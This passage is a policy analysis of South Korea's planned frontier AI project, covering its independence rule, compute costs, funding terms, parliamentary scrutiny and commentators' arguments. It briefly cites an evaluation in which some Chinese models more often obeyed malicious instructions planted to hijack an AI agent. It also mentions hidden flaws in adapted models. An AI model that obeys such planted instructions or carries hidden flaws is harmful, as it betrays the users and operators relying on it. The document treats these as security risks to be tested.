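The older national foundation model project requires teams to train their models from scratch. The ministry lets them use published designs and open-source code, but they have to start with random parameters and train them themselves, rather than build on an open-weight model whose parameters someone else has already trained.

The rule caused the project's biggest dispute. On 1 January 2026 the head of another Korean AI company, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from one of Z.ai's. Upstage invited critics to inspect its training records the next day, and its accuser apologised. Naver Cloud's model processed images with a component whose parameters came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver admitted this but argued that the component was standard and that it had built the core of the model itself. In mid-January the ministry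 removed Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement, although its scores would have been high enough to continue.

So the older project lost one of Korea's most experienced AI developers because of the rule, over a component that reads images. The rule also leaves teams unsure how much they may borrow, which handicaps a country whose best chance is to learn quickly from others.

The ministry has not said whether the rule will apply to the frontier AI project. Nam reported in early October that the ministry would announce the application criteria later that month.

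The rule would add little cost if only the final training run is counted. Kimi K3's training compute, for example, has to be guessed, but if 3% to 5.5% of its parameters are active and Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the main run took 2 to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Korean cluster could do that in five to ten days for $9 million to $17 million. Including experiments, at the usual ratio of final runs to R&D compute, the total would be very roughly $40 million to $170 million. The delay would matter more than the money, because a team that starts with Kimi's parameters has a strong model to improve from the first day, while a team that starts from nothing may need a year to build one.

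Without the rule, however, the official target makes little sense. Anyone can already match China's best open model by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro and paying for the machines to run it. The 4.7 trillion won has to buy the ability to build the next one if Moonshot stops publishing. The sensible compromise would be to require self-trained parameters for the main language model and let the developer borrow image components, test models and outputs whose licences allow it.

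### People and parent companies

The leading Chinese labs have experience that a newcomer cannot quickly buy. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and has been training large models for years, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund's engineers and computers from the beginning. Their spending in any single year therefore understates what a newcomer would have to spend to get the same result. Z.ai's total spending since 2022 is a fairer comparison. It equals 35% of the Korean budget, so Korea could match it and still have money to recover from quite a few mistakes.

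Korea also seems to have skilled developers, though not necessarily in the teams that received most of the state's chips. In August, Motif came within 6 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, well ahead of the three larger teams.

Hiring is the weak part of the plan. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek pays junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000. The ministry's whole talent budget of $19 million would cover one year's salary for 95 to 190 people at DeepSeek's rates, or 54 at the American rate, so private investors will have to pay for most of the staff.

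The larger Chinese developers also share costs with other businesses. Alibaba can train Qwen in data centres that its cloud customers help pay for, and improvements to the model help it sell cloud services. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own computers and customers. A Korean company set up only to build a frontier model would have to cover all its costs from one product. A consortium that included a cloud or telecoms company would be closer to the Chinese arrangement.

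### Two developers outside China

Two companies outside China, Mistral and Amazon, have recently tried something similar. Mistral, based in Paris, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. A company with funding on the Korean scale can therefore build and publish a very large model. But a large model is not necessarily a good one, as LG's and SK Telecom's models have shown, and Kimi K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison on 3 December.

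Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was about twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi in that comparison. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Amazon told investors in February to expect about $200 billion of capital expenditure this year. It has all the Nvidia chips it wants, makes its own chips and can pay any researcher's salary, but Ergo is still behind Kimi, which was made by a Beijing startup founded in 2023.

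## Whether the private money and the organisation will follow

Ryu's forecast of a model close behind China's best depends on private investors adding a "corresponding" amount to the state's 4.7 trillion won. No company appears to have publicly committed any money yet. This is unsurprising, because the ministry has not told companies what they would own, who would run the project or how they might make money from it.

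### The terms so far

| Question | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | Single firms, consortia and special purpose companies (SPCs) |
| Who may lead | Startups, large companies, universities and researchers |
| Private contribution | Compulsory, but with no stated ratio |
| SPC | Undecided |
| Foreign investors | Not yet seriously considered |
| Financial review | By the Korea Development Bank, taking considerable time |
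| Returns | The public benefits through the state's shares, on unknown terms |

The entries on applicants come from the Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网, and most of the others come from Ryu's answers in 안's transcript. Ryu spoke of an "anchor company" with other participants around it, but he had no criteria for choosing the anchor company or the participants. He said people had assumed there would be an SPC because the state was buying shares.

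The matching requirement conflicts with the promise of a fair chance for startups. Motif made the best of the four Korean models tested in August, but a small research company is very unlikely to have 4.7 trillion won. It could take part only with a rich partner, who would probably want control. The ministry could reduce this problem by applying the requirement to a consortium as a whole and letting the technical leader receive shares in return for its know-how.

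Even large technology companies would struggle to match the state's money. Naver and SK Telecom each made an operating profit of somewhat under 2 trillion won in 2024, so matching it in full would cost either of them more than two years' profit. Samsung and SK hynix, whose chip profits help finance the state's new fund, are among the few Korean companies that could easily afford it.

Admitting foreign investors would give the project more potential sources of private money. But a foreign shareholder with voting rights could weaken Korea's claim to control the model. The ministry might offer non-voting shares to avoid this.

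An SPC would let rivals such as LG and SK Telecom own parts of the same developer, and it would keep the state's money separate from their other businesses. But it would start with no staff, code or customers. Buying shares in an existing company would avoid that problem but tie the state to one firm.

The bank's review could be difficult under either arrangement, because a bank normally asks when an investment will pay for itself, and a model built for national security may never do so. A stricter review will also be harder to finish by February.

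### The October audit

The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha questioned Bae about the project twice. On 6 October, five weeks after the cabinet approved the money, he asked who had decided to put 4.6 trillion won into shares, and where. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and had discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities, according to *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의* (서, 2026). He also said that the plan was still at the "ideation" stage and that officials had not written up all the minutes.

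On 23 October Park described a larger project with 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could hand a monopoly to a particular group, and that raising the 11 trillion might put pressure on businesses. Bae replied that the president had not ordered the project. He said the open call and the use of equity were meant to keep the state from favouring particular firms, and that nobody had yet decided whether to set up a special-purpose company (SPC) (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*).

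The 11 trillion won is for now Park's figure rather than the government's, and its source is unclear. Bae neither confirmed nor disputed it in the answers that 서 reports, and Ryu had given no such number three weeks earlier. It would mean 2.2 won of private money for every won from the state, which is a lot for "corresponding" investment.

Bae's reply covers how the state will choose a developer, but not how much power the developer will have afterwards. The winner's advantage could be even greater than under the first plan, which involved two companies, because the new one may end with a single recipient. Equity helps a little, since the winner has to give up part of the business in return. An open call will protect against favouritism only if the ministry publishes its criteria before the bids arrive and its scores afterwards.

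서 reports no answer to Park's point about pressure on companies, though the point deserves one. The ministry regulates the telecoms operators it may ask for money, and it also hands out GPUs in the older competition, so a company might reasonably worry about the consequences of refusing.

### Three possible budgets

The table compares three totals: the state's money alone, the state's money with equal private matching, and Park's figures. The GPU row assumes that private investors would also spend 82% of their money on hardware at the ministry's price. The rows below it divide each laboratory's figure by the Korean total, so 9 means nine times the Korean total.

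| | State alone | Equal matching | Park's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in won | 4.7 trillion | 9.4 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Total in US dollars | 3.5 billion | 7 billion | 12 billion |
| Vera Rubin GPUs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 34,000 |
| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2026 estimate | 9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, R&D payments to Microsoft, 2025 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, all compute, third quarter of 2026 times four | 11 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
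| Anthropic, R&D compute, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek, funding raised in October 2026 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Moonshot, funding raised in July 2026 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Z.ai, all research and development, 2025 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The yearly ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic understate their lead over Korea if Korea's money has to last longer than a year. The state's contribution is in the 2027 budget, but private investors could pay theirs over a longer period. If each total had to last three years, OpenAI's estimated R&D compute for 2026 would be 27, 13 and 8 times Korea's yearly amount.

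The state's contribution alone far exceeds Z.ai's figure, so private money makes little difference to that comparison. But DeepSeek's latest funding round is bigger than any of the three Korean totals.

The extra money also buys less time than one might expect. Suppose the size of the cluster rises in line with the budget. The number of months for which a larger budget keeps Korea at the same distance from the largest training runs is then:

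extra months = 12 × log(budget multiple) ÷ log(yearly growth in training compute)

At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, equal private matching would make up five or six months, and Park's 16 trillion won would make up nine to eleven. Either amount would make up more time against Chinese labs if the chip shortage slows their growth.

Ryu's goal depends less on matching private money than he suggested, at least for the first model, because the planned cluster is large enough to train it. Private money matters more for salaries, electricity and the larger cluster Korea would need by the third year. Investors would therefore help most by committing money for 2028 and 2029 rather than paying everything at the start.

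### Other public money

No official has announced state money for the project after 2027, although the Future Response Fund could probably provide some. The Assembly cut the fund's programme spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). But the cut came largely from moving 11 programmes, such as marriage and birth grants, to other parts of the budget (이데일리, 2026, *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관*), so it is not a sign of weaker support for AI.

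A large addition during the year would probably need a vote, since the government can now change only 20% of the fund's spending plan by itself, down from the 30% first proposed.

The government launched the Public Growth Fund in late 2025 to invest 150 trillion won ($112 billion) of state and private money over five years in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other fields. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms by November and will invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors in 2027. Matching the state's contribution to the frontier AI project in full would take nearly half of that 10 trillion won.

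Matching is useful partly because it tests whether investors will risk their own money on the project. If much of the match came from a fund that the state helps to finance, the project could reach 9.4 trillion won without passing that test. The ministry should say whether such money counts as private.

Korea's sovereign wealth fund, KIC, may become another source of money. The government plans to give it a 20 trillion won vehicle for investing in critical industries, according to *South Korea set to enhance KIC's role in strengthening AI development* (Lee, 2026). Neither this money nor the Public Growth Fund's appears to be earmarked for the frontier AI project.

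### What a company would get in return

In mid-October, the reporter 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still could not tell what they might gain from taking part. The obvious attraction is hardware. With equal matching, an investor who puts in one won gives the developer two won to spend. On Park's figures, the developer gets only 1.45 won, so the deal gets worse as the ministry demands more private money.

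Investors will also want a profit. Suppose they match the state's money and all the shareholders, including the state, expect 8% a year. The GPUs the state pays for also lose a fifth of their value each year if they last five years. Each year, the developer would then have to earn, after salaries, electricity and other running costs:

9.4 trillion × 8% + 3.85 trillion ÷ 5 ≈ 1.5 trillion won

That is about $1.1 billion, and it leaves out depreciation on any hardware bought with the private half of the money. To earn this, a Korean model would have to compete with Chinese models that anyone can download and with better US models.

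This is why both industry and academics want the state to create the first demand for Korean AI, as 김 found. The 2027 budget provides a little of that demand. According to 서, it allocates 250 billion won to a free chatbot and AI agents that run on Korean models, enough for about 10 million users a day. Three consortia, whose members include Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, won the work in August. Even if all of this money went to the frontier developer, it would be only a sixth of the 1.5 trillion won, and some of it has to pay for GPUs. The state would have to buy far more, or persuade Korean industry to do so.

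A requirement to publish the model's weights would make it even harder to turn a profit. Companies that want to run the model on their own machines would benefit, but they could do so without paying the developer. Ryu's published answers do not settle whether there will be such a requirement.

The state could attract investors by agreeing to take its profit last, but that would weaken Ryu's case for equity. The public's share also depends on how much others invest. If everyone buys ordinary shares at the same price, the state would own half the company with equal private investment and 31% on Park's figures.

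Control may matter more than dividends. Under Korean company law, changing a company's articles takes two thirds of the votes cast. The state could block such a change with half the shares, but could not be sure of blocking it with 31%. If the model is the strategic asset Bae describes, the ministry needs a special share or a contract that prevents a sale abroad, and should settle this before it chooses investors.

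### One developer or several

The companies and experts Ryu consulted wanted the ministry to concentrate its resources rather than just give more GPUs to each of several rival teams. Critics of the older competition had also complained that the final choice took a long time.

A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 79 days on the whole planned cluster, but about eight months if three teams each had a third of the GPUs. By then, the Chinese models they are trying to match would have improved. The teams could take turns on the full cluster, but the last one would wait more than five months to start. Separate teams would also each pay for much of the same data and many of the same experiments.

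A contest does reduce the risk of choosing badly, though, and Motif's elimination in August suggests that the risk is real. The ministry could recover from such a mistake in the older, much cheaper competition, but Bae told the Assembly that failure of the frontier AI project could seriously affect the economy and industry.

Much of the money could still be useful if the project fails, because the GPUs would still work. The contract would need to let the ministry move them to another team if the developer misses agreed targets. The ministry could also let two teams test their designs on the older chips during 2027 and give the whole Vera Rubin cluster to the better team. That would keep some competition at the stage where it costs least, and the new chips will probably not arrive before October anyway.

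### The order of the two selections

The December call overlaps with the older competition. The two winners of that competition may get priority in the new selection, 이 reports, but they will not be known until mid-February.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would therefore have to negotiate with investors before anyone knows which of them has the advantage. An investor who waits for the result would have about two weeks before the planned start in March. A company outside the competition cannot tell how large the finalists' advantage will be. Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said the ministry could not announce details before the budget was final.

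The simplest remedy is to let applicants add or change partners after the February result. Moving the frontier decision to April or May would also give the Korea Development Bank more time, and would do little harm if the new chips come late in the year.

### Who would build the model

Researchers' pay is a small problem compared with chips. A team of 300 would cost $105 million a year if each person earned about $350,000, as junior researchers do at the leading US labs. That is over five times the state's talent budget but only 3% of its total contribution. Senior researchers would cost more, but private investors could pay for a strong team if they put in even a fraction of what the state does.

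Finding the people may be harder. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif and Naver Cloud all have engineers who have trained large models recently.

A consortium would need some of the best engineers from competing companies, and each company would be tempted to keep them for its own products. The ministry also plans to support the two finalists from the older competition until the end of 2027, so their engineers would be busy with their own models during the frontier project's first year.

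A new company could compete for staff by offering them shares, which is easier for it than for a large group running a single project. But the shares will attract people only if they expect the company to last, and the state has so far budgeted for one year.

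## What outside commentators say, argument by argument

Most outside commentators argue about what the 4.7 trillion won is for and how the ministry should spend it, and few have said outright whether it is enough.

| Argument | Main speaker | Concerns | Speaker's possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's money is small and scattered | Kim Kyung-jin, former lawmaker | Amount and use | None apparent |
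| The goal is undefined | Choi Kyoung-jin, Gachon University | Target | None apparent |
| Two programmes split resources | Lee Seong-yeob, Korea University | Use | None apparent; once a ministry official and a law-firm lawyer |
| Korea lacked a strategy | Han Dong-hoon, independent lawmaker | Target and use | Political rival of the government |
| The state should buy Korean AI | Ko Byoung-chul, Keimyung University | Use | Also wants GPUs for university labs |
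| Basic research needs money too | Kim Kee-eung, KAIST | Use | Runs an AI research centre |
| Korea needs its own model | Lee Seung-hyun, Gachon University | Target | Long-standing advocate of the idea |
| A country can do well without one | Singapore's Economic Development Board | Target | Recruits foreign companies |

### The sum is small and scattered

Of the outside commentators, Kim Kyung-jin comes closest to judging whether the amount is enough. In *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* (김, 2026), he notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and that no Korean company can invest on that scale. The frontier AI project's US$3.5 billion is about half a percent of that total.

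If Korea wants to help lead the way to superintelligence, as Bae has suggested, this comparison is enough to show that the sum is too small. But the comparison is a poor test of Ryu's goal, because Z.ai has built a strong open-weight model for about a third of what Korea plans to spend.

Kim Kyung-jin wants Korea to keep trying, but with the government and companies pooling their money, GPUs, data and staff in one company. He cites Bae as saying that 10,000 B200-class GPUs in one place would be enough to attempt a model at the level of Claude Mythos. The B200 is a Blackwell chip with about a quarter of the training power that Nvidia projects for the Rubin GPUs Bae had spoken of in June. If 10,000 B200s are enough, the planned cluster is about four times as large as necessary. The state's problem would then be organisation more than money, since it had already secured 35,000 GPUs by October.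 The ministry could clear this up by publishing the calculation behind Bae's estimate.

Kim Kyung-jin would let participating companies use the computers to build their own services, in proportion to their investment. This would attract investors but could defeat the purpose of pooling. If private investors matched public funding equally, they would own half of a 20,000-GPU cluster. If they used all of that half for their own services, the national model would have 10,000 GPUs, the same number as without their investment.

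The ministry itself seems to have had a larger total in mind. *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) cites industry sources who said one option was for the state to take 30% of a special purpose company and for private firms to invest the rest. If the state's 30% is 4.7 trillion won, private firms would have to invest about 11 trillion. Park Jeong-ha quoted the same private contribution in October, so his figure probably came from this option.

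### The goal is undefined

Choi Kyoung-jin, director of Gachon University's Center for AI, Data and Policy, told Lee of The Korea Times that the older national foundation model project was also meant to produce a frontier model when it began. "But today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," he said. He wants the government to state what it aims to achieve and how long it expects that to take.

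His criticism is about the target, but whether 4.7 trillion won is enough depends on the target. The planned cluster would have plenty of chips to train a model about a year behind China's best, but far too few to train one a year behind the leading US labs.

The ministry could already give a rough timetable. If the chips arrive when expected and the developer needs 100 days for the main run and three months for further training and tests, the model will be ready between about April and September 2028. The call for applicants should set a release date as well as a maximum lag, and will show whether the ministry has taken Choi's advice.

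Choi also warns against paying twice for the same datasets. The two projects could do this, but the waste would be small. According to *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (이, 2026), the older project's support includes 10 billion won for the joint purchase of copyrighted works and 3 to 5 billion won a year for building and processing data. If each of the three teams gets the yearly sum, the total is at most 25 billion won, about 3% of the new data budget of 800 billion won. The ministry could avoid this waste by buying licences that cover both projects.

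### Two programmes split scarce resources

Lee Seong-yeob, who wrote that column, is a professor of technology management at Korea University. In August, before the ministry announced its two-track plan, he recommended that it first consider turning the older project into the frontier project. He also questioned whether another elimination round was the best way to choose a developer. By October he doubted that the older project was still needed. If Korea builds a frontier model, he said, companies and public bodies are likely to use that model instead.

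The ministry had in fact first planned something close to his August proposal, but dropped it for fear of seeming to favour particular firms.

Closing the older project would free little computing power. Its two finalists would have about 2,000 B200s between them in 2027, if the ministry keeps its original promise. The new cluster would have the computing power of about 40,000 B200s, so the older project's chips would add only 5%. The older project had also cost just over 200 billion won by its second evaluation, or about 4% of the new budget. Lee Seong-yeob's argument is stronger when applied to engineers, who are harder to share.

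Bae replies that industry also needs models suited to each field. "Not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model," he wrote on Facebook, as quoted by Nam. He wants companies to choose a model by its cost, speed, security and specialisation. Companies' behaviour supports him, since many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models even though the best closed US models are more capable.

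But those Chinese models are also the main threat to the older project. Alibaba's small Qwen model outscored all three remaining teams' models in August and is cheap to run. Whether or not Korea has a frontier model, the older project needs to produce something that Korean companies prefer to Qwen. A successful frontier developer could also make smaller models by distilling its large one, which weakens the case for training them separately.

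The ministry could settle most of this disagreement by publishing how many companies use the finalists' models in paid work, how many tried them and went back to a Chinese model, and why they went back.

An industry official told Nam that any frontier project should build on the older project, because companies had already committed significant resources to it. Those companies would benefit, so the advice is hardly neutral. Ryu does not want concern for the finalists to distort how the ministry allocates the new money, according to the transcript by 안.

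### Korea lacked a strategy

Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker who led the People Power Party in 2024, rejects the explanation that the AI landscape has changed. He wrote on Facebook that US and Chinese AI was already advancing when the older project began in June 2025. "What was lacking was our strategy," he added, according to Nam.

Han is a political rival of the government, but the figures partly support him. In late 2026, each remaining team has about 1,000 B200s, which provide about as much computing power as the 2,048 older chips DeepSeek used to train V3 before the Korean competition began. A plan to reach 95% of the best models' performance should have allowed for the rapid growth in training compute.

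Bae gives a reasonable explanation for the number of chips. He wrote in late September that the state did not have enough GPUs when it designed the project, as 서 reported. A shortage does not explain why the ministry divided the chips among five teams, though the contest did help it learn which teams were good.

The ministry's planning papers from 2025 would show whether officials expected such growth but lacked the chips, or failed to expect it. The ministry's budget request for 2028 will be a more useful test. It asked for the 2027 money in May 2026, so it will presumably make the next request in May 2027. If it asks for little or nothing to expand the cluster, it will be repeating the mistake Han describes, with a much larger sum.

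### The state should be the first customer

Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, worries more about what happens after Korean companies build their models. He told 김 that the government should be their first customer, so that startups can show other buyers a record of sales. He wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean services and develop as few chatbots of their own as possible, because public chatbots could take business from private companies.

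Other people in the industry want much the same, and most of them have a commercial interest. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, wants the state to create early demand and to judge its budget by how many companies grow. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korean IT services industry association thinks the budget gives software companies too little. Park Ji-hwan, the head of ThinkForBL, fears that pursuing quick results will send the money to large companies and institutes. A frontier training run needs most of its chips in one place, so Park's concern is easier to address in the other half of the 9.4 trillion won AI budget.

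Britain already does something similar to what Ko proposes. Its government has set aside £180 million, about 309 billion won, to buy research and development from AI startups and small companies, according to *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026). One of the first contracts went to Doubleword, which will spend 18 months working on cheaper ways to run models on state computers. It will also compare open-weight and closed models by performance, cost, speed and energy use to help the government choose between them.

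A scheme the size of Britain's could make a real difference to a startup but would not support a frontier developer. Even if the supplier had no costs, the whole scheme would cover only a fifth of the roughly 1.5 trillion won the developer would have to earn each year if private investors matched the public money equally.

Korea's free public chatbot programme also creates demand, through quotas. Participating companies must use Korean models that meet the older project's independence standard for at least half of the service. A company with its own model must also use other Korean companies' models for at least 30%. These quotas guarantee some use, but they give buyers who are free to choose no evidence that the models are worth using. The 이 column also warns that a free service could compete with private ones if the state expands it too far.

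Ko's argument is about how money is used, mostly money outside the 4.7 trillion won. Contract renewals would be the best evidence for it. If public bodies keep paying for Korean models after openly comparing them with foreign ones, other customers have a reason to buy them too.

He also wants the government to publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and to reserve some for small companies and universities. Reserving a fifth of the new cluster for them would lengthen a 79-day training run to 99 days. The state's older GPUs could meet the same need with less harm to the frontier project.

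### Catching up should leave room for basic research

Kim Kee-eung, a professor at KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, heads the National AI Research Lab. He said he fears the larger AI budget will still leave too little for developing fundamental technology. He said catching up matters, but he also wants the government to pay attention to the young researchers and students preparing for the future.

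His centre could benefit from such a change, but he has a good case because the frontier project's talent budget is tiny. Setting aside 1% of the project's budget for basic research would provide 47 billion won, almost twice the talent budget. At the ministry's prices, that is less than the cost of two of the cluster's 140 racks.

Korea could also need the research for the project itself, because a developer that follows Chinese labs depends on their published methods. If those labs stop publishing their model weights, they may stop publishing their methods too, and Korea would need people who can find new methods.

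So far there is little sign that the frontier project is taking money from basic research, since it draws on a new fund. Showing otherwise would require comparing the ministry's basic-research grants before and after 2027 and checking whether university groups lose their best students to the new developer.

### The case for a Korean model

The fullest argument for building a Korean model is a September column by Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University. He admits that the usual objection sounds sensible, since ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April, US models perform better and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. He thinks buying AI would be reasonable if it were only another industrial product.

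His economic argument starts from the balance of payments. South Korea exported $192.4 billion worth of chips in the first half of 2026. It also ran a $6.44 billion deficit in knowledge services, the largest since late 2010, and a record deficit in software copyrights, which include payments for AI. He says 70% of the value of a token goes to the model's owner, while chips, power and data centres share the other 30%. He argues that Korea earns its money from only part of that 30%. As companies replace labour with AI, wages that used to stay in Korea become payments to foreign developers.

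The 70% looks too high. In 2025 Anthropic had at most 40% of its revenue left after paying for the computers that served its customers. That share has since risen, so his split may describe the future better than the present. But a Korean developer would also have to pay foreign suppliers, above all Nvidia. The import bill is still small next to chip exports. Lee Seung-hyun reports the Bank of Korea's view that AI payments are not yet large, although they are growing very fast. He also notes that Korea has no statistics on how many tokens it imports, which would be the first data to collect.

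His security argument is stronger. He cites the loss of access in June, and points out that in September three US agencies advised AI companies to switch accounts suspected of distillation to weaker models without telling the users. A Korean customer wrongly suspected by a US company might never know it was getting a weaker model. Chinese open-weight models avoid that danger, but users cannot easily check what their developers trained into them. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as US models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack an AI agent. The US government wants other countries to avoid Chinese AI, so Korea should repeat the test itself.

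Lee Seung-hyun wants government, finance, defence and major industries to have a Korean model to fall back on if a foreign one becomes unavailable, which he compares to emergency lighting. But he also writes that most work doesn't need the best and most expensive model, and a backup doesn't have to be as capable as the model it replaces. So his security argument supports the older, much cheaper project at least as well as the frontier one. The frontier project needs a further reason, such as defence against attackers who use the newest models.

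Korea is at least a plausible country to attempt a competitive model. In the post that 서 reported, Bae pointed out that Stanford University's AI Index counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, the third-highest number after the US and China. The count measures activity more than quality, but it does mean Korea has several teams to draw on.

### The case for using other people's models

Adapting an open-weight model would be far cheaper. Further training on the Korean cluster with a tenth of Kimi K3's estimated training compute would cost about $1 million to $2 million. Staff, data and the machines to run the model would cost more, but the state already has many of the machines. It could have a tested copy of the best open-weight model ready for the next loss of access months before the first Vera Rubin chips arrive.

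A Korean team that has the weights can also train the model to resist hijacking and test whether the training worked. But the team cannot rule out a well-hidden flaw, so the most sensitive defence systems might still need a model that Koreans trained from scratch.

The main weakness of adapting an existing model is that it falls further behind as newer models come out. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last strong model China published, its lag behind the best closed models would grow from three months to about 15 within a year. Korea could slow that growth with further training, but only if it had the people and computers for serious model development.

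If the 4.7 trillion won is insurance in case Chinese developers stop publishing, whether it is worth the price depends on how likely that is and how much the loss would cost. The government could estimate the cost partly from what happened in June, by asking the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the affected companies what stopped working during the 18 days, what they used instead and how much they lost.

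The head of the Singapore Economic Development Board's Korean office said in Seoul on 27 November that Singapore is not a suitable place to develop frontier models, 김 reports. Singapore instead invites the world's AI companies to test their technology and develop new services there. The board's job is to attract companies, so it has an interest in promoting this approach. But the consultancy BCG placed Singapore, which has no frontier model, alongside Korea among its seven leading AI countries in October, in a ranking that also covers how ready an economy is to use AI.

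Korea has reasons to choose differently from Singapore. It has about nine times as many people, large manufacturers with their own data, and companies that already train large models. It also has more to lose if a foreign government restricts access, because its factories and armed forces could come to depend on AI. Singapore's example shows that Korea can benefit from AI without the project, but not that the project would fail.

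The United Arab Emirates combines both approaches. It develops its own Falcon models and is building a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Nvidia and other foreign companies. The site would have 20 to 40 times the power of the planned Korean cluster. Hosting on this scale brings investment, but the US could still restrict the models that run there.

Sharing the cost with other countries gets less attention in Korea. On 2 December, Mistral, ASML (the Dutch chip-equipment maker) and other European companies agreed to cooperate on large computing facilities and industrial AI. Japan's Sakana AI, which used to combine and adapt foreign models, is now developing its own. Building a model jointly with a Japanese or European partner would give Korea less control, but the combined budget would pay for a larger cluster, and it would be harder for any single government to cut off access.
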